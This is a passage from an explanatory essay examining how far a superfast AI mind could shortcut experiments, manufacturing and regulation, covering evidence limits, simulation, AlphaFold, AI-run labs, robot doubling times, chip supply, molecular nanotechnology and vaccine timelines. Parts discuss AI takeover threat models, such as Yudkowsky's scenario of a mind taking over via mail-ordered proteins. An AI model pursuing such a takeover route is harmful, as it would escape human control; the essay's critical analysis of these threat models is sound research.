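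Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that the equations of general relativity are very short, so a mind that ranked hypotheses by simplicity would put them near the top. But to explain a video, the mind also has to suppose that there is a planet, an apple and a camera, which take much longer to describe than the law. The law might also have played no part in producing the images. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's essay are computer graphics, and the software that made them contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

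titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the mind would consider general relativity fairly likely, and the reply succeeds against that claim. The weaker claim, that the mind would think of it, is more plausible. Einstein himself started from the idea that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which is close to titotal's spaceship. But a hypothesis that the mind has no reason to prefer does not save it an experiment.

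### Counting evidence in bits

Information theory measures how much evidence a mind needs to choose between hypotheses. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. To single out one of N equally likely hypotheses, a mind needs log₂(N) bits, or about 20 bits for a million hypotheses. On average, n bits of evidence can reduce the number of hypotheses by at most a factor of 2^n.

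A lucky observation can rule out more hypotheses than an average one. If only one of a million equally likely hypotheses predicts a flash of light, seeing the flash immediately identifies the correct hypothesis, but the chance of seeing it is only one in a million. The evidence limits how much a mind can learn from an observation on average, however fast it thinks.

Yudkowsky accepts this limit and states a version of it in the essay, but he argues that it lies far above anything people achieve. A single webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contains 7.4 million bits before compression, and 20 bits are enough to choose among a million hypotheses. But nearly all the bits in the frame describe things like the colour of the apple, and practically none bear on whether gravity weakens with distance. titotal compares this to using a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the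 lens cap on. Later frames also add less and less, because they mostly repeat earlier ones.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simpler example. Someone with three siblings says that the first is male and the second is female. No mind could work out the sex of the third from that, even with unlimited time, because the statement contains no information about it.

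The computer scientist adds that a mind may be unable to find an answer even when the data determine it. A map contains all the information needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but there are about 10^372 routes to compare. This example is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians have found the shortest route through 85,900 points by proving that most routes could not be the shortest, without checking each one. Careful thought can sometimes make a seemingly hopeless calculation manageable, but nobody can count on that for every problem.

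The essay's main argument is that learning takes many steps in sequence. A mind that starts from nothing has to form simple concepts before harder ones that build on them, so it cannot jump from three pictures to a theory of gravity. But a superfast mind would take those steps much faster than a person. titotal also expects that an AI with the same information would reach our laws of physics far faster than people did. A superfast mind could also start with everything in the textbooks, so it would have little need to rediscover gravity. It would still need answers that no textbook contains.

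### Substitutes for a test

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* lists six ways a mind could use thought to reduce the number of tests it needed or the time they took.

Sometimes a mind can find the answer already in earlier observations. This method suits a superfast mind best, because it takes almost no calendar time. It fails when the remaining hypotheses all predict the same observations, or when nobody recorded the quantity that would tell them apart.

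The mind could also look for a quicker test that was about as reliable. Engineers who want to know how a plastic will age often heat it, because many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C rise. At that rate, a ten-year test would take seven and a half months at 40°C above normal. But the result is misleading if the heat starts a reaction that wouldn't happen at room temperature. To rule that out, somebody has to compare heated samples with samples that aged naturally.

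Many rough tests can together be as reliable as one careful test. If 101 independent tests are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all use the same contaminated chemical, they may all be wrong. Running tests in parallel also saves little time when each result determines what to test next, as the online explainer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* acknowledges.

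A single complicated experiment can answer several questions if the mind is good at separating the effects in the results. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of ten ingredients improve a mixture. If the ingredients' effects add up, testing twelve well-chosen mixtures is enough to estimate all ten. But if each combination's result is unrelated to the others, the researcher has to test all 1,024 combinations, because analysis can't predict the results of the untested ones.

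An AI might also use faster apparatus. The supplement suggests that instead of ordering many drugs separately, it could order one bacterium with the genes to make them all. It might even design a bacterium that took instructions by radio. This would save time on ordering and handling, but it wouldn't speed up the biology. *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, takes about 20 minutes to divide, which is 38 subjective years at s = 1,000,000. Someone would also have to develop the radio-controlled bacterium with existing, slower equipment.

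The last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. The supplement says GPS satellites did this by carrying two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The satellite that tested the theory in 1977 actually had a correction that its controllers could switch on, so the engineers didn't have to settle the question before launch. The controllers still ran the test, leaving the correction off for about 20 days. They found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the amount Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched the correction on.

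This approach fails when the hypotheses require designs that cannot be combined in one machine, or when there are too many hypotheses to allow for. Ten open questions with two possible answers each make more than a thousand cases. The approach also gives no protection against a possibility nobody has considered.

The supplement points out that people already think more before acting when tests are harder to run. Programmers can try a change in minutes, so they experiment constantly. Engineers can rarely repair a space probe after launch, so they think much harder beforehand and give it general-purpose instruments for experiments they haven't thought of yet. But they also spend years testing the parts on the ground, and they rely on laws of motion that earlier observations confirmed.

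### Einstein and the Human Genome Project

The supplement's main example of thought getting ahead of experiment is general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, and that the delay held up no real progress because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right. The wait was eight years only if it is counted from 1911, when Einstein predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, to May 1919, when British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse. His 1911 figure was half the correct one, and he corrected it in November 1915, when he completed the theory, three and a half years before the eclipse.

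Einstein found the right figure without any new measurement of starlight, which supports the supplement's argument. Mercury's orbit supports it too. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. General relativity gave the right amount with nothing to adjust. A rival theory that Gunnar Nordström proposed in 1913 gave the wrong amount, so the old data were enough to choose between them.

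But those data came from about 150 years of telescope observations, by astronomers who did not know their records would be used to test a new theory of gravity. The example shows how much a mind can do with the right records, but not how often such records exist. The supplement adds that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. This is true, but it leaves out the time needed to develop spaceflight.

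The Human Genome Project removed a bottleneck mostly by means other than thought. Its fastest stage came somewhat earlier than the final two years given in the supplement. In about fifteen months up to June 2000, the project's draft grew from about 10% of the genome to about 90%. The laboratories had installed large numbers of new automatic sequencing machines, and competition from Celera, a private company, gave them a reason to hurry. The work was also easy to divide, because the machines could read millions of DNA fragments in any order.

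Thought replaced some of the laboratory work. Celera skipped much of the slow mapping that the public project did first, and used computers to work out how the fragments fitted together. But about 8% of the human genome remained unread until 2022. Much of it consists of long repeated stretches, and short fragments from different copies look alike. No amount of calculation could put them in order because the data lacked the necessary information, so researchers had to wait for machines that could read much longer pieces.

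### Why known laws do not make prediction cheap

Another way to avoid an experiment is to calculate its result. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms and molecules very well, but the amount of calculation required limits how far even a superfast mind could use those laws to replace laboratory experiments in chemistry and biology.

In the most direct approach, an exact quantum description needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and two have a million joint arrangements. For N electrons the number is

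1,000^N = 10^(3N)

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Those electrons can be arranged in 10^84 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer a million times as powerful could handle only two more electrons.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons instead of every joint arrangement. The computation it requires typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a million times more computing power allows 100 times as many electrons. But simple versions can be wrong by a factor of two about a semiconductor's band gap, the property that determines the colour of an LED. More accurate methods require much more computation and still miss by around 10% for some materials. Researchers have to compare an approximation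 with measurements to find out where they can trust it.

Even an exact method would need an accurate description of what it was simulating. A real piece of silicon contains impurities that change its behaviour, and somebody has to measure them. We know much less about the exact contents of a living cell.

A designer can avoid some of these problems by choosing components that are easy to predict. If the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% for reasons too complicated to calculate, a machine that applies 10% more than the usual amount will still work. An inaccurate simulation can also be good enough to reject most of a thousand candidate materials and leave a few to test in the laboratory. These methods could save a fast mind many experiments. It is unknown whether they would let it produce a working version of Yudkowsky's protein device with very few experiments, because the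 parts would have to be both easy to predict and able to do the job.

The mind's computers would also stay at their old speed. A simulation of a protein's movements usually advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so one millisecond of movement takes 500 billion steps. Specially built machines can run about a million steps a second for a small protein, so the simulation would take almost six days. A mind with s = 1,000,000 would wait about 16,000 subjective years for the result, while the same millisecond of movement in a real protein would last about 17 subjective minutes.

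Simulation saves time only when it runs faster than the experiment it replaces. If a one-day simulation replaces a one-year experiment, the mind gets its answer 365 times sooner, however fast it thinks. A fast mind might improve on that by inventing better algorithms. But it would have to run each new program to see whether it worked, and for a mind thinking a million times faster than a human, a five-minute trial would last nine and a half subjective years.

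### What AI has learned from old experiments

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, avoids most of this calculation. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, using patterns it learned from known examples instead of solving the equations of physics. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and many were accurate enough to use in place of a measured structure.

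AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 examples that biologists had measured and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. It has produced more than a thousand predictions for every measured structure, but it depended on half a century of laboratory work. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and a protein's shape alone does not show how well the protein will do a job. A superfast mind might make similar gains in other fields where people have built up large, consistent collections of results, but few fields have a collection as good as this one.

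In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that began with a search of existing data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. The company says this work would have taken an expert weeks or months. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, which would take one agent more than two years without a break.

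The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which make DNA copies of RNA. An agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of short DNA repeats next to the gene for one of these enzymes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. The agents also reanalysed raw data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers recorded the viral RNA in infected bacteria. They found high levels of RNA from the repeats, which suggests that the enzymes use it.

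Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had analysed the same 2022 data a year earlier but had not published its findings. Its members regularly used Claude at work and had shared a draft paper about the enzymes with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models, though he says he cannot be sure. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

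The dispute makes it hard to compare Claude's 21 hours with Mestre's four years. Mestre suspects that the agents had help from his group's work. If they did not, they independently found in a day something that specialists considered worth years of study, though those years also produced a patent filing, a dissertation and a draft paper. In either case, the agents relied on DNA that people had collected from oceans and soil and on an experiment others had already done. Human scientists carried out Anthropic's own laboratory tests, and at the time of the announcement nobody knew what the enzymes did.

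### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

When the existing data run out, a fast mind needs a laboratory that can produce new results quickly. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared them and measured how much protein each one made, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

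In six rounds over six months, researchers tested 29,527 mixtures, or about 36,000 counting every plate they ran. The best mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 made some progress by thought alone. Before it had seen the paper that set the earlier record, it suggested several ingredients that had been critical to that result. But it still needed experiments to find its best mixtures, and the lowest cost fell with each round.

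The laboratory also needed people. In the first round, identical mixtures often produced very different amounts of protein. Staff found that some chemicals were coming out of solution and that a machine was dispensing others inaccurately, so they changed the solutions. Before the fourth round they improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper reporting the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges the need for experienced operators and says that "ultimately biology still requires testing and iteration".

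A mixture that worked well for one protein did not always work well for others. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve more proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts for a standard laboratory test to detect. A more sensitive test detected nine.

Most of the time saved came from running tests in parallel. A typical test took 20 hours, so running all 29,527 one after another would have taken 67 years. Six rounds of 20 hours take only five days, less than 3% of the six months the project took. The rest of the time went on work such as preparing materials, moving plates through the machines, fixing problems and designing the mixtures. If a faster mind and a larger, faster laboratory had reduced that time to nothing, the six rounds would have finished about 36 times faster. Finishing in less than five days would have required fewer rounds or shorter tests.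 The laboratory ran some plates for only six hours, so shorter tests were possible, and six rounds at that length would take a day and a half.

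## How quickly slow manufacturing could be made fast

A fast mind that wanted faster factories would have to build the first of them with slow ones. This is the bootstrapping problem. Even if the mind had a design for a machine tool that worked a thousand times as fast as any other, the first one would need steel, motors and chips that today's suppliers would deliver at today's pace, so the tool could speed up production only of the machines built after it.

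How quickly manufacturing could be made fast depends largely on the doubling time, the time a stock of machines needs to produce an equal number of new ones. Going from 10,000 capable robots to 10 billion, more than one for each person alive, is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576). That would take about 20 years if the stock doubled every year, 5 years if it doubled every quarter, and 20 weeks if it doubled every week.

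Faster thinking helps here only by shortening the doubling time. If each one-year doubling consisted of three months of design followed by nine months of building, an infinitely fast designer would cut the doubling time to nine months, and the 20 doublings would still take 15 years. To finish in five years, the designer would also have to cut the building time from nine months to three.

### Getting more from human workers

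In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how short the doubling time could become. An industrial explosion is growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later and go more slowly than rapid progress in AI software. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

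In their first stage AI directs human workers, so it needs hardly any new equipment. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones, through which an AI could watch the work and give each person advice in real time. It could also improve the running of whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, from three sources:

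- Workers could become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better organisation could triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- The number of manual workers could double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

*The Industrial Explosion* suggests, in a forum summary, that this could happen within a few years. A tenfold gain looks high, though. Top firms do well partly because they employ better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the first two figures probably counts some of the gain twice. Without extra machines, extra workers also add little except by running the existing machines for longer, and a factory that already works two shifts a day can add only one more. But even a twofold gain would help with bootstrapping, because it would come from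 factories that already exist.

### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A large set of factories would make the parts for more robots and factories, so the set as a whole could reproduce itself, although no single robot would. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the first doubling would take, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

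One way to estimate how quickly manufacturing could expand is to calculate how long factories take to produce their own value. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of factories and equipment they owned. At that rate they would need about two years to produce as much as they owned, or about 1.4 years if they could put each new machine to work immediately. Davidson and Hadshar think abundant AI could make factories two to four times as productive, and estimate that this would cut the time to about a year or less.

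The other way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to between one and two years, because such rapid growth would soon require new factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings the estimate back to about a year. They trust this method less than the first, and at one point describe the likely initial doubling time as "a few years", so the one-year figure is very approximate.

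Manufacturers also depend on mines, power stations and builders, which have to grow too. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, accounts for this using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Suppose an economy had only one industry, with $1 million of machines that produce $1 million of goods a year, and used up $300,000 of those goods on materials and repairs. If it continuously turned the other $700,000 into more machines, it would double in about a year. With 402 industries, the calculation finds the fastest rate at which they can all grow together while each supplies what the others need.

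Damon Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double roughly every year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they make up a small share of output. An economy that put only half its output into growth would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and there would be nobody to work in extra factories.

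The two estimates agree, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting their first method. Both estimates also assume that AI can do practically all physical work. Binder concedes that people might still have to do one task in 20, but argues that output could then grow twentyfold before there were too few workers.

Neither estimate depends on how much faster than a human the AI thinks. Binder assumes AI that does human work at a competitive cost, with no new technology, so his doubling time of a year or two is roughly what minds no faster than ours could achieve with robots. To beat that, a superfast mind would have to find better ways to produce things.

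His figure is also for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double when starting from today's economy. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, because power stations and grids are already large and expensive to extend. Robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

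### If the doubling time itself shrinks

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots become half as expensive to build, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from studies of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the cost of building one halved. The average for the whole economy is three doublings. This makes a large difference in the example of 10,000 robots.

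| Doubling time | Time from 10,000 to 10 billion robots |
|---|---|
| One year throughout | 20 years |
| One quarter throughout | 5 years |
| One week throughout | 20 weeks |
| One year at first, halving after every 5 doublings | 9.4 years |
| One year at first, halving after every 3 doublings | 5.9 years |
| One year at first, halving after every doubling | 2 years |

In the three accelerating cases, the early doublings take most of the time. When the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take half of the 5.9 years. A superfast mind would therefore gain most by shortening the first stage, when it has only slow tools.

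Such a trend cannot continue forever. In the last row, the final doubling would take one minute. Davidson and Hadshar get similarly absurd figures when they extend their own curves to 100 trillion robots, the number they think 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power, with a doubling time of less than a second in their fastest case. For their third stage, they use living things to set a more believable limit. They also warn that if one essential kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than the rest, it could hold everything else back.

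### Converting factories in wartime

The Second World War is the best-known example of people quickly changing what factories make. American firms built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. Ford began work on its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, completed its first bombers in autumn 1942 and was producing about one an hour in 1944. Production of machine tools, the machines that make other machines, rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942.

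All this happened with known technology and people thinking at ordinary speed. But most of the increase came from diverting resources. Car makers stopped making cars, and their workers, steel and buildings went into weapons. The whole American economy grew by only about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944. An industry can grow quickly by taking resources from others, but once it has taken what it can, it can grow no faster than the economy that supplies it.

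*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares several such cases. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the war and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry, despite huge government spending. During the war in Ukraine, small workshops raised production of first-person-view drones to more than two million a year without purpose-built factories. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If a sudden demand for robots had the same effect, output of established kinds of robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

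### Robots in 2026

The capable robots assumed in these estimates do not yet exist in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Most could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or publicity, so this growth is a poor guide to what would happen if robots became useful. Ordinary robotic arms are far more common. Deloitte, a consultancy, predicted that factories would have installed about 5.5 million industrial robots by 2026. But annual output of arms was doubling only about every eight years, and somebody has traditionally had to program each of an arm's movements in advance.

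Building a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take a manageable number of factories, about 20 the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

Some parts would run out sooner. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, and a humanoid needs one at each major joint. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about three million precision planetary reducers a year. Their humanoid design needs six, so robot makers could build only 500,000 of these humanoids a year even if they bought every reducer. Suppliers could expand, because reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do.

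Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build robots, so a superfast mind might do better.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a much faster expansion. Superintelligent AI directs the conversion of car factories, and robot production rises towards a million a month within about a year. The scenario cites the Second World War as a precedent. Its robots include driverless vehicles and assembly-line machines, but if all of them were humanoids of the kind just described, a million a month would require 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times present output. Denain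 and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in reducer output is plausible by 2030, after three years of urgent expansion.

Critics of *AI 2027*, including titotal, have mainly attacked its forecast of how soon AI would automate AI research. The manufacturing forecast is open to doubt even if that date is right. Retooling a car plant would take most of the year, and its suppliers would have to retool too. Superhuman managers might overlap these jobs, or design robots that need fewer scarce parts. Wartime experience suggests that people can double output about once a year, and going from 16,000 humanoids to 12 million would take between nine and ten doublings.

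### Chips, memory and power equipment

A superfast mind would need chips for itself and for its robots, and chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little over two and a half years. Once a plant is running, an advanced chip takes about three months to pass through it.

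With such delays, rapid growth requires companies to start building plants long before they need them. If a plant takes three years to build and capacity is to double every year, companies must always have seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. If capacity doubles every two years, they need only about 1.8 times as much. Somebody also has to make the equipment for all those plants. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It ships a few dozen a year, each with more than 100,000 parts.

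Memory chips were already scarce in 2026, and the chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the largest makers of memory for AI, expects the shortage to last through 2030. The shortage is partly the result of memory makers choosing to expand cautiously, because they have lost a lot of money after building too many plants. Buyers could persuade them to build more by promising to pay for the output whatever happened, but the new plants would still take years.

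Power equipment has similar delays. In 2025 American buyers waited about two and a half years for a large transformer, and makers of large gas turbines were taking orders for delivery near the end of the decade. A factory can build a transformer in months, but it has to complete earlier orders first, which accounts for most of the wait. A project that needed one transformer might therefore pay another buyer for its place in the queue, but a project that needed as many as the whole world makes in a year would have to wait for new factories.

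The delays therefore depend heavily on the scale of the project. Yudkowsky's protein route avoids most of them because it begins with one small order and then grows by itself. The robot economy that Binder describes would face all of them.

### Whether one project could do without everyone else

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small project could grow by itself. His late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the question appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Modern producers, he argues, are productive because they depend on suppliers all over the world, but people who write about the future tend to imagine small groups that supply all their own needs, like the tribes in which humans evolved. Small independent units keep getting more capable, but connected ones do too, and they remain far ahead.

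Hanson's post *Whither Manufacturing?* applies this to hopes for a household machine that could make anything. Large plants often produce each unit more cheaply. A tank's capacity grows with its volume, while the cost of building it grows roughly with its surface, so a plant with 1,000 times the capacity costs only about 100 times as much. But small local plants save on transport and deliver sooner, so the better choice depends on the product. Hanson sees no general trend towards local production.

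Hanson adds that manufacturers often don't fully know how they achieve the quality they do. Some of the knowledge exists only in the habits of skilled workers. He cites the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as someone who had the main ideas early. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, all meant to help the team develop still better tools. The team lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them.

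A superfast mind might weigh large and local plants differently than humans do. In a later discussion of *Whither Manufacturing?*, a reader observed that the main advantage of a nearby general-purpose plant is speed, since a product could arrive within hours of the order. A human customer may not pay much to save two days, but a mind with s = 1,000 would save more than five subjective years, so it might accept a far less efficient plant. It would first have to get a plant that could make everything it needed.

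In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky argues that molecular manufacturing would remove the dependence on suppliers. Engelbart had to buy chips and electricity from companies whose products he could not improve. A machine that built things from atoms would have its raw materials all around it and could make its own solar cells for power. The project could then use each improvement to help make the next, without waiting for anybody else. A commenter asked why such a project would ignore outside resources. It could still use them, but it would no longer be limited by how fast outsiders could supply them.

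Yudkowsky concedes in the same essay that machines can reproduce themselves partially, making 90% or 99% of their own parts while still needing "one last expensive computer chip". If each machine needs 1% of its parts from outside, and outside supply doesn't grow, total production can grow to 100 times what the suppliers could have supported alone, but no further. Yudkowsky also accepts that molecular manufacturing might develop gradually across many countries. He thinks design would remain difficult after manufacturing became easy, because people completely control every bit in a computer and still need millions of programmers to make computers useful.

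They disagreed most sharply over the protein route. Hanson said that taking over the world might require more than a few proteins ordered by mail. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, are already fairly general molecular factories and can reproduce themselves. In fact, only the whole cell can reproduce itself, because a ribosome cannot make its own RNA and depends on hundreds of other molecules. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was assuming extreme intelligence in a week-old machine that had done nothing in the world except order some proteins.

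Hanson accepts that growth could become very fast. IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes him as saying that once machines can do almost all human tasks, simple models allow the economy to double in "a month, a week, or even less". In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a message to an online discussion group, he grants that a plant able to copy itself within a year could give its first developer a large and sudden advantage. He expects the whole economy to speed up together, whereas Yudkowsky thinks one project could outpace the rest. A superfast mind that had to trade with a slow economy would still have to wait for its suppliers, at least until they became faster too.

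### Machines made of molecules

Very small self-reproducing machines are the third stage of the industrial explosion. Small machines have less material to move and more surface for their size through which to absorb it, so they can copy themselves sooner. Davidson and Hadshar use living things as evidence of how fast this could be. Bacteria double in minutes or hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy, so Davidson and Hadshar also consider animals with brains. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and can lay 100 eggs a day, so its population can double in roughly a day in ideal conditions. Rats take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar infer that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson later discussed the case for weekly doublings, and the limits set by natural resources, with Will MacAskill in the podcast *When will AI transform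 the physical world?*

Flies and rats get the complicated molecules they need by eating other organisms, an advantage that machines might lack. Plants and some bacteria start from simple chemicals, but a machine that had to refine its own metals and make its own chips would have more to do than any animal. So the fact that some complex things can reproduce within days doesn't prove that factories could.

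The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea of molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an online essay, contrasts it with ordinary chemistry, in which a chemist mixes large numbers of molecules and lets them collide until the right ones react. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, building a structure piece by piece. Proponents hope to build a nanofactory this way, which could make many products, including another nanofactory.

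Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said that to control a reaction, a machine would need "fingers" to hold every atom near the reaction site, and that so many fingers would not fit. He added that the atoms would stick to the fingers and be hard to release. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together precisely without them.

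The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they need water and that nothing that works in water could make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, moving molecules mechanically along something like a very small assembly line. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee that they react in the intended way.

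Smalley's first argument fails against what Drexler actually proposed, but his second is harder to dismiss. The molecular machines in cells can copy themselves and build things as large as whales, but only from soft biological materials and mostly in water. Nobody knows whether machines made of a hard material such as diamond could do the same with few enough errors. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could achieve, and it recommended experiments to find out.

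Progress since then has been slower than the early forecasts predicted. Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would exist within 30 years, according to *Drexler’s Nanotech Forecast* (2022), a blog post, but they did not arrive by 2016. Physicists can move individual atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope, and IBM researchers spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. But this method builds one structure at a time, very slowly. At one atom a second, assembling a microgram of carbon would take about 1.6 billion years. Making a useful amount would require either a huge number of tips or machines that copy themselves, and nobody has built such a machine.

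Research on biological materials has gone further. Scientists now design proteins that don't exist in nature, and they fold DNA into boxes, hinges and simple moving arms. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineered proteins could help build the first molecular machines, which could then build better ones from harder materials. This is the bootstrapping problem on a smaller scale, because designers would need to test each generation of machines before using it to make the next. Nobody knows how many tests the route from protein to diamond would need.

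## Whether human institutions would hold a fast mind to their pace

A fast mind with a working design, and a factory ready to build it, might still need permission to use it. Regulators, managers, customers and voters all take time to decide, and they decide at human speed. If D in the formula calendar time = T/s + D includes the wait for permission as well as making and testing, we can split it in two:

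D = F + C

No decision can remove some delays, such as the weeks an immune system needs to respond to a vaccine. Other delays, such as the wait for a committee's next meeting, are ones people could remove by deciding differently. Faster thought shortens neither kind by itself, but a mind that prepared or argued well might persuade people to shorten the delays they control.

### A vaccine designed in two days

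Developing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine involved both kinds of delay. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later Moderna, an American biotechnology company, and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design, which they never changed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome appeared. A mind that designed it instantly would have saved two of those days, or 0.6%.

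| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses, and preparing the first trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparing the large one | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

The vaccine's design took two days only because other researchers had done the hard parts. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that it provokes a weaker immune reaction. By 2017 another group had found that changing two amino acids holds a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that a vaccine needs. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health were already working on a vaccine against MERS, a related virus, so they could put the new virus's spike into an existing design. Without those results, even a superfast mind would have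 had to wait for the experiments that produced them.

In a written debate in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, disagreed about how much institutions would slow the effects of AI. Yudkowsky said that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that "the rest of the time is bureaucratic time rather than technology time".

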